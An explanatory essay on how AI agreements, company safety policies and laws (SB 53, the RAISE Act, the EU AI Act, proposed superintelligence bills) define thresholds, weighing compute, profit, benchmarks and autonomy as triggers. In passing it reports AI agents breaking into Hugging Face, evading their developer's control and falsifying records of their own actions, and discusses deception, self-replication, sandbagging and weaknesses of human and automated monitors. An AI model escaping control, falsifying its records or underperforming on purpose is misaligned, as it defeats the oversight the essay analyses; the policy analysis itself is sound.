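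The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. The original freelancers spent an average of about 29 hours on each project. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects.

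The two tests came out about a month apart, and the best results were nearly 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects. Part of the gap comes from the kinds of work tested, since many freelance projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional design, which the agents of the time handled badly. The rest probably reflects the difference between skill and autonomy. In GDPval, somebody has already picked out a well-defined piece of work and gathered the materials. A freelance project has many parts that must fit together, and the client rejects all of it if one essential file is broken.

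Both sets of scores are old by late 2026. Axios reports that Astra can build a 3D city scene and create an animated car transmission, which is close to the kind of work earlier agents failed at on the Remote Labor Index. So the 2.5% doesn't show what current models can do. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left its own test of economic work out of the Astra launch materials. The omission is awkward because OpenAI's president was welcoming the AGI era, and its Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

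If a contract had to define AGI, a set score on a test like the Remote Labor Index would be better than the Charter's definition or $100 billion in profit. The parties would still need to agree on the edition and on whether to count projects or their value, because an agent could complete half of the projects by doing mostly the cheap ones. They would also have to accept that the test leaves out physical work and most work done with colleagues over months. The score could help a government prepare for job losses, since it would rise before employers had reorganised around the new systems. It would be little help in judging the risks of weapons or hacking, because no freelance client is likely to order that work.

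### Where a profit trigger works

Profit is a sensible trigger for a clause about who shares the profit. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that an AI company promise in advance to give away part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits ever become enormous. The clause measures profits as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and the company gives away a larger share of them as they pass successive thresholds.

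Suppose a company signs a Windfall Clause that promises a fifth of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A company that made $2 trillion would owe a fifth of the $800 billion above the threshold, or $160 billion. A company that made $100 billion would owe nothing, although a profit of that size was supposed to mark the arrival of AGI in the Microsoft contract. The gap between the two thresholds is even larger than these figures suggest, because the Microsoft contract counted total profits over many years, while the Windfall Clause counts a single year's profit.

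The delay that makes profit useless as a safety trigger does little harm in a promise to share windfall profits, because the company owes nothing until it has the money. The threshold is a share of world output, so it keeps pace with inflation and growth. The promise also costs the company little while such profits still seem unlikely, so that is presumably the best time to ask for it.

Competition affects this clause too, but less perversely. If rival developers drive prices down to cost, no company earns a windfall, and customers receive much of the benefit through lower prices. But people who lose their wages to the same systems may not be among those customers, and the clause would give them nothing. If twenty companies each earned just under 1% of world output, they would also owe nothing, even though their combined earnings would be almost a fifth of that output. A government that wanted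 to share those gains would have to tax the whole industry's profits instead of waiting for one company to reach the threshold.

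## How do laws define the trigger?

Unlike a contract or a company's own safety policy, a statute binds developers who never agreed to it, so legislators have to decide which developers to cover as well as which harms those developers must guard against. The main American and European laws on advanced AI use training compute, sometimes combined with revenue, to determine which developers have duties. Autonomy appears mostly in their definitions of harm.

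### Who has to comply

*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers have extra duties if they and companies under common control had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two figures. The compute figure comes from a 2023 presidential order on AI, since revoked, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* identifies as Executive Order 14110.

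The EU's AI Act defines its trigger by ability. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

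| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Can officials add or excuse a model because of its abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for the extra duties | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the extra duties | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the extra duties | No |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵, as a presumption | No test | Yes, both |

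In the three states, every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, which includes capability thresholds they set themselves. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to require such audits.

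None of the three state laws stops a developer from training or releasing a model because of what the model can do. The European Commission has stronger powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

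The revenue test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a company that sells nothing could spend its investors' money on an enormous training run, use the model only for its own research, and have no duty to report on the risks of that internal use. The test is still harder to game than a profit milestone. Because the states count gross revenue, a developer can't stay below the line by spending its income on the next training run.

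### Why legislators chose compute

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend any changes. The department must aim for definitions that let a developer find out early, preferably before training begins, whether the law applies. The definitions should also be simple to apply, and someone other than the developer should be able to check them.

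Compute does well on all three criteria. Developers have to plan large training runs in advance, and SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts a run that it intends to make large enough. An auditor can check the developer's figure against records of how many chips it used and for how long. Autonomy does badly by comparison, because nobody can calculate a model's time horizon before the model exists, and METR usually needs a week or more to do so afterward. As long as California keeps these criteria, the department is unlikely to recommend using autonomy to decide who has to comply.

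Early coverage is useful because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act may also cover unreleased models. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It adds that officials should adjust the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with benchmarks.

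### How a compute threshold goes out of date

When algorithms improve, a developer needs less compute to build an equally capable model. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. If a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, another developer could match it with fewer than 10²⁶ after eight months, and the state laws wouldn't cover the new model. After two years and nine months, matching it would take fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and the EU's presumption wouldn't apply either.

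As leading developers keep using more compute, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are far behind the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had already pressed for a higher number to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

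Raising the threshold would fix the second problem and make the first one worse. Which problem matters more depends on whether the law is supposed to cover the most advanced models or the dangerous ones. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and California's department must keep its definition aimed at "the frontier". But a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when better models come out. California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need more legislation.

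Compute thresholds also leave out the computation a finished model uses while it works. The EU counts the computation a developer uses to improve a model "prior to deployment", including to generate synthetic training data, and SB 53 counts training and later modifications. GPT-6 Astra worked on its browser exploit for 29 hours, and a smaller model given that much time might do things that nobody would expect from its training compute.

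Simply adding this computation to the total would make the total depend on how many customers a model has, so a harmless but popular chatbot could cross the threshold a year after release. The EU deals with popularity separately, by presuming that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The original bill, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The definition in the final law doesn't mention distillation.

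The state laws are also unclear about models that two companies train in turn. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵ more. The count includes the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company used enough by itself. A court might attribute the first company's computation to the second, though the text doesn't plainly require it.

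### Which harms the states count

Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in that incident:

- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
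- act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The weapons condition depends on skill. The condition for cyberattacks and other crimes depends on exercised autonomy, meaning whether anyone was supervising the model at the time rather than whether it could have acted alone. The last condition depends on what the model does to the people trying to control it, regardless of its skill or independence.

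New York and Illinois use the same words for all three. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* also finds that New York's definition matches California's, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the two identical. But the chart shortens the second condition to "no meaningful human intervention", which changes its meaning. Suppose a hacker watches a model carry out an attack, ready to stop it, but never needs to. The attack meets the shortened condition because nobody intervened, but it probably doesn't meet the one in the statute, because the hacker was supervising.

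The weapons condition is less demanding than the company thresholds in that nobody has to show that a novice would do better with the model than with the tools available in 2021. The law excludes information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's equally helpful chatbot, although Google allows itself a similar argument when it assesses remaining risk. The law doesn't define "expert-level", which could be hard to apply to a model that usually gives excellent advice but occasionally gives disastrous advice.

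The cyberattack condition leaves a large gap. In the 2025 attacks that relied on Claude, people still made a handful of decisions. If those decisions counted as meaningful intervention, a similar campaign would fall outside the condition even if it caused $2 billion in damage. SB 53 requires developers to assess and report what their models could do, which is just as useful when a human criminal is involved. Legislators may have reasoned that the police can already prosecute a person who directs a crime, but SB 53 regulates developers and doesn't punish attackers.

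The gap is also hard to reconcile with the law's findings, which list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks that concern the legislature. OpenAI and Google assess whether their models could help human hackers anyway, so the gap has little practical effect for now. But if either company stopped, it could argue that its framework still covered every catastrophic risk the law defines.

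#### Would developers have to report a breach like Hugging Face?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face evaded OpenAI's control, but they killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. A smaller event can still be a "critical safety incident". Developers must report these within 15 days in California and, once the newer laws apply, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

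METR found that some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so the exclusion for tests may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the falsification was too minor to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the statute gives no way to measure the increase.

New York's original bill would have made the question easier to answer. It set a higher casualty threshold of 100 people and did not list evading control as a separate harm. But its list of safety incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the National Law Review reported. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the state would have needed to show only that the attack was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, without proving deception. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amended version, with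 California's wording, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Where autonomy enters European law

In the EU, a model's autonomy can help determine whether its developer has duties. When the European Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it must weigh criteria that include the model's size, training data, users, tools and "level of autonomy". The Commission advises that autonomy or the use of tools "can be decisive". It can therefore cover an efficient model that works well on its own, which California has no way to do.

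The law doesn't specify a level of autonomy or a way to measure it, so a developer can't tell in advance when its model will qualify. More detail doesn't seem to be coming soon. In February 2026 the Commission prioritized reviewing the compute threshold and put off work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

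Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four risks that signatories must always assess. One is loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and models autonomously creating or improving other AI systems.

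| Harm | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The model gives expert-level assistance | The model makes attacks much easier for malicious actors or much more harmful |
| Cyberattack | The model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | The model enables large, sophisticated attacks, whoever directs them |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer or user | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
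| Manipulation | Not listed | The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people |
| Minimum scale | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A significant impact on the EU market, with no figure |

The EU's wording is better on cyberattacks because it also covers human attackers. On loss of control, both wordings are useful. "Evading" describes something a model does, so investigators can look for it in the records after an incident. Developers can test beforehand whether people can "reliably" direct or stop a model, and people could lose that ability without any evasion, for example if so many services depended on a model that nobody dared switch it off.

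The code also separates two meanings of autonomy that the state laws do not distinguish. It lists "capabilities to operate autonomously" among the things a model can do, and puts the "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" in another list with access to tools and the number of users. A third list covers tendencies such as lawlessness and power-seeking. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider what its model could do alone, how much freedom people give it and how it tends to behave. The code sets no level for any of these, and signatories choose their own risk tiers.

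### Bills that define superintelligence

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The AI must be able to operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" while pursuing broad objectives. It must match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains. It must also potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

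Autonomy is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The bill doesn't specify how long a "long" stretch is. Astra's 29 hours of unaided work might qualify, but breaking into one browser is hardly a broad objective.

The bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about their models for a testing programme, and forbid them to deploy a model until they complied. Training compute above 10²⁶ operations triggers those duties, as in the state laws. The definition of superintelligence wouldn't trigger anything automatically. The department would use it when advising Congress on how close AI systems were to that level and what to do about it, including possible nationalisation. Vague wording does less harm in a definition used for advice than in a clause that decides whether a company may release a product. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025),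 a supportive analysis from an AI safety organisation, finds only a handful of small issues with the bill. It was still a proposal in February 2026.

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" extremely broadly, to include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction" or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. A chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200 would arguably count. This definition could be tolerable in a programme that collects data, since officials can ignore trivial cases, but it would be unworkable as a trigger for shutting a model down.

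*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes far heavier consequences and doesn't require autonomy. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison.

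A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar may welcome that, since they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. But people facing prison need to know which systems the law covers, and the word "broad" is little help. Adding Hawley and Blumenthal's autonomy condition would at least exclude a system that only answers questions, however well. It would do so even if the system could help a group of people seize power, unless the second part of the definition covered it.

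On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", without setting a threshold for the term. The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the new term covers spam filters as well as GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who now writes a contract or law about superintelligence should define the word in the document.

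The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day made voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those commitments depend on a date, not on a model reaching a certain level.

### What self-driving cars can teach

Road law has a more developed definition of autonomy. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel this way safely and legally in the places and conditions it is meant for. The safety principles used in that decision must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent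 human drivers.

Authorisation changes who is responsible. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company named in the authorisation is responsible instead. If the person needs to take over, the car has to give a warning and enough time to do so, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. The person remains responsible for other things, such as insuring the car.

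The Act rightly considers ability before exercised autonomy. The government first tests whether the car can drive safely without supervision, and responsibility moves only when someone uses it that way. The phrase "with a view to immediate intervention" is more precise than California's "meaningful" because it specifies what the monitoring is for. A passenger who happens to glance at the road isn't monitoring in this sense. An AI law could similarly define an agent as unsupervised when nobody is watching it with a view to stopping it before it does something irreversible.

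By that standard, much of the monitoring of AI agents wouldn't count as supervision. OpenAI relies on automated monitors, which aren't "an individual", and gives its staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false, which isn't immediate. A law for AI would probably have to accept automated monitors, since no person could follow hundreds of agents at once. It would then need a test of whether those monitors work.

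The standard of a careful and competent driver is harder to transfer. Driving is one activity with a rulebook, and millions of human drivers provide a comparison. A general-purpose agent might edit spreadsheets and search for security flaws, and no single human standard covers both. The government could authorise an agent for one job in one setting, much as it authorises a car for certain roads. Feng and colleagues propose similar autonomy certificates, which a developer would have to renew when the agent's tools or setting changed.

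Moving responsibility away from the user is riskier with AI agents than with self-driving cars. Few destinations a passenger might choose are dangerous in themselves, but an agent's user may ask for a cyberattack. If the law excused users whenever nobody was monitoring the agent, a criminal could escape responsibility by not monitoring it. An AI version of the rule would have to hold users responsible for the goals they set, and developers responsible for harmful methods that the user neither chose nor could reasonably have foreseen.

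The two kinds of law also attach opposite consequences to autonomy. A carmaker has to prove that its car can drive safely unsupervised before anyone may use it that way, so it has a strong reason to demonstrate the ability. An AI developer can usually let its agents work unsupervised without permission, and evidence that they do it well may bring extra duties under its own policy. A licensing rule like the one for cars would instead give the developer a reason to produce that evidence. Regulators would also need a way to catch developers who never applied for a licence, which is easier with cars on public roads than with models running inside a company's own data centre.

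## Should autonomy be the general trigger, and who would decide?

Road law applies special rules once a car can drive without supervision. Some writers on AI would similarly make autonomy the main test of how strictly to control all AI systems.

### The case for autonomy

Dangerous projects often fail because an engineer notices that something looks wrong, a colleague refuses to help, or somebody calls the police. A system that works unsupervised takes all of these people out of the project, which could matter more than a further gain in skill. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, warns that AI could separate the making of destructive technologies from the social and legal systems that hold people responsible for them.

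Autonomy also multiplies the effect of a system's skill. If an agent needs ten minutes of a person's attention every hour, one person can run six at once. If it needs one minute, the person can run 60. If it needs none, the number depends only on how many chips the owner can get.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025), would rule out the highest level of autonomy. On the paper's five-level scale, a model at the lowest level has no influence on what a program does next. At the second level it chooses between paths, at the third it picks tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

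Mitchell and colleagues considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. They found only growing risks for nine of them, and a mix of risks and benefits for the other five. Their most concrete argument is about security. Below the top level of autonomy, developers control what code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the top level writes its own code and can open routes its developers never thought of, much as OpenAI's agents did when they turned a software-installation service into a way onto the internet.

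In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake.

The paper surveys possible effects and doesn't measure how often they occur. Its scale also doesn't isolate how closely people supervise a system. A coding assistant ranks at the top level even if its user reads every line before it runs, while an agent with ready-made payment tools could send money unsupervised and rank one level lower. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues limit full autonomy to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". That would exclude an assistant confined to a secure test environment, but its classification would then depend on how well the confinement works.

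Aguirre's more moderate proposal would apply the strictest rules to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong autonomy means that a system can do complex, many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". A self-driving car has strong autonomy, but GPT-4 doesn't. Strong generality means that a system has a wide range of uses, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. Strong intelligence means that it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

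A developer's duties depend on how many strong properties its system has. If it has one, the developer has no duties during training but may need to make a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, before deployment. If it has two, the developer must register with a national authority, then submit a safety case and independent audits. If it has all three, the authority must approve a safety plan before training starts, and the finished system must have a killswitch that nobody can remove.

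Developers of systems with all three would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive.

### What autonomy alone would miss

A general autonomy trigger would miss two dangers. A chatbot that only answers questions can still help someone make a weapon, and research can double in speed while people still do almost half of the original work. Aguirre accepts the first point in a footnote, writing that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive".

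Autonomy is also a matter of degree. If each agent needs one minute of a person's attention an hour instead of ten, that person can supervise 60 agents instead of six. If the owner has chips for only 60 agents, removing the last minute adds no output. Much of the increase in output can therefore happen before agents reach a threshold for full autonomy.

A defender of that threshold could answer that somebody might still say no in the last minute. This is a better argument than the one about output, but it depends on whether that person would notice anything in that minute.

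Skill and autonomy are hard to separate in practice too. Aguirre concedes that greatly improving one of his three properties in a system tends to improve the others, and that a very capable general system may be difficult to keep passive. His phrase "can easily be made to" partly addresses this problem, because a developer couldn't escape the rules by selling a capable agent with its tools switched off. But a regulator would then have to judge what someone else could build from the model.

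### Should a clause say "and" or "or"?

A clause that mentions both skill and autonomy can require both or accept either. The table applies each rule to four invented systems. "Skill" means expert-level performance at the system's main task.

| System | Skill? | Autonomy? | Could it cause a catastrophe? | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology adviser that only answers questions | Yes | No | Yes | Misses it | Catches it |
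| Unattended agent that orders stock as well as an average clerk | No | Yes | No | Correctly ignores it | False alarm |
| Hacking agent that breaks into networks unaided | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catches it | Catches it |
| Unattended translator of novels | Yes | Yes | No | False alarm | False alarm |

The "and" rule produces one miss and one false alarm, while the "or" rule produces two false alarms and no misses. If crossing the threshold only leads to more testing, catching the virology adviser is worth two false alarms. But if crossing it stops a company's work, the "or" rule would needlessly shut down a stock-ordering agent.

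Measurement errors widen the difference. Suppose a test for skill and a test for autonomy each detect the property 90% of the time when it is present and wrongly report it 10% of the time when it is absent. If the errors are independent, an "and" rule catches 81% of systems that have both properties, and an "or" rule catches 99%. Among systems with neither property, the "and" rule wrongly flags 1% and the "or" rule 19%. Adding a third "and" condition with an equally accurate test would lower the 81% to 73%. It would also give a developer another way to avoid the trigger, because hiding any one property would be enough.

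Aguirre avoids a simple choice between the two rules by using tiers that add duties for systems with more strong properties. But counting properties gives odd results for these four systems. The virology adviser and the stock-ordering agent each have one strong property, so they start in the same tier. If the hacking agent can only hack, it shares the next tier with the translator and misses the strictest one because it isn't general. National authorities could still demand more evidence about the hacking agent, since they would judge its risk of major harm. Limiting "skill" to dangerous fields such as virology and hacking would sort the four systems better than counting does.

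### Would a human reviewer make the system safe?

Any clause triggered by a lack of supervision gives a company a reason to add a supervisor, if only in name. Suppose a reviewer handles 600 requests in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful one arrives about every 17 working days. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time, so the company's records would look excellent.

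Conscientious reviewers also have trouble. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose system stayed equally reliable were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People monitored the system well when that was their only task.

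Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* that people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Both experiments used short laboratory tasks, so they don't show how well an engineer supervises an AI agent for a week. But they suggest that a supervisor with other work to do will miss more mistakes, and that a consistently good agent may be harder to supervise than an erratic one.

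*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Human review may therefore be useful for a mediocre agent and add little for one that outperforms its reviewer.

A clause could test whether supervision works instead of counting supervisors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

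An inspector could test the people who review AI agents' requests by planting harmful requests among the real ones, as airports project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If the reviewers caught all of 59 randomly chosen planted requests, the inspector could be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of requests like those planted. They might still miss a request that a deceptive agent had disguised better than the inspector did.

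Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already contains a small trigger based on autonomy. Its risk reports must cover any internal model that the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A company could say that its research wasn't fully autonomous if it assigned one researcher as a nominal reviewer to sign off on every project. The loophole is limited because Anthropic must also report on internal models that it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports.

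### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US government in 2026 was directly about human involvement. The company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

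According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

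The government has good reason to worry about depending on a supplier that could change or withdraw a model during a military operation. It can also argue that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law. But a developer may know more than its customer about how its model fails, and companies often refuse to sell products for uses they consider unsafe. Punishing a company for asking for limits would also discourage others from proposing them.

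Even if the two sides had agreed to exclude autonomous weapons, they would have needed to define them. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might satisfy that by choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit. If Anthropic's term required a person to approve every strike, it would have been much stricter.

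A person who approves every strike may also have little time to consider each one. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If ten people shared 1,000 decisions over 12-hour shifts, they would have about seven minutes for each decision, while a hundred people would have more than an hour.

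One strike in that war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. A supplier that knows so little can't tell whether its customer is respecting a limit on autonomous use. But giving the supplier enough access to check, and enough control to stop a violation, could create the security risk that the government alleged. A security-cleared inspector whom both sides trusted would be a better judge than either party.

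### Companies that judge themselves

Microsoft and OpenAI could agree on an expert panel to verify AGI because each had reason to watch the other. A company that writes a safety policy has no such counterpart. OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue.

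Self-assessment has practical advantages. A company's own staff know how they trained a model and can test it long before release. They can also act without first negotiating an outsider's access to trade secrets. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical shows that a company assessing its own model can reach a conclusion that is to its own disadvantage.

But outsiders often can't check how well the internal process works. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. If the public can't easily tell whether the team of assessors still exists, it can hardly judge how independent they are.

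Outside testing is also uneven. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* compares the evaluators listed in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model released before Astra. SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested biological capabilities. Irregular, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research tested whether the model would deliberately underperform. The post found no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

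That gap is a particular problem for self-improvement. Outsiders can test a finished model on biology questions, but the best evidence about research speed comes from a company's own projects, which it has strong reasons to keep secret. An evaluator would need access to those projects as well as to the model. The list of names also doesn't show who decides the rating, since an outside tester may supply evidence without having any say in the result.

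### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI reserves the option to relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful. The argument for this is that keeping them may achieve little once customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI says it would first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed. Fortune reports that critics of the 2025 framework singled out this provision.

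If several companies adopted the same rule, the least careful one could lower the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, with safeguards that rate 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. The first two could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third, as OpenAI's policy requires. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk would prevent some of these reductions. But each company might conclude that its own added risk was small, even if the combined increase was large.

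Anthropic's old policy had a similar escape clause, alongside what many readers took as a firm promise to pause if the company couldn't make a model safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise, and it now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic gives several reasons. It found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because models approached a threshold without clearly crossing it. It took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. It also says that one company may be unable to meet the highest security standards alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It could have kept its promises by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat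 their purpose.

Critics reply that a promise was useful because it would bind when keeping it became difficult. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They still came to view it more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also worried that keeping the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to describe its added risk as small even when it wasn't.

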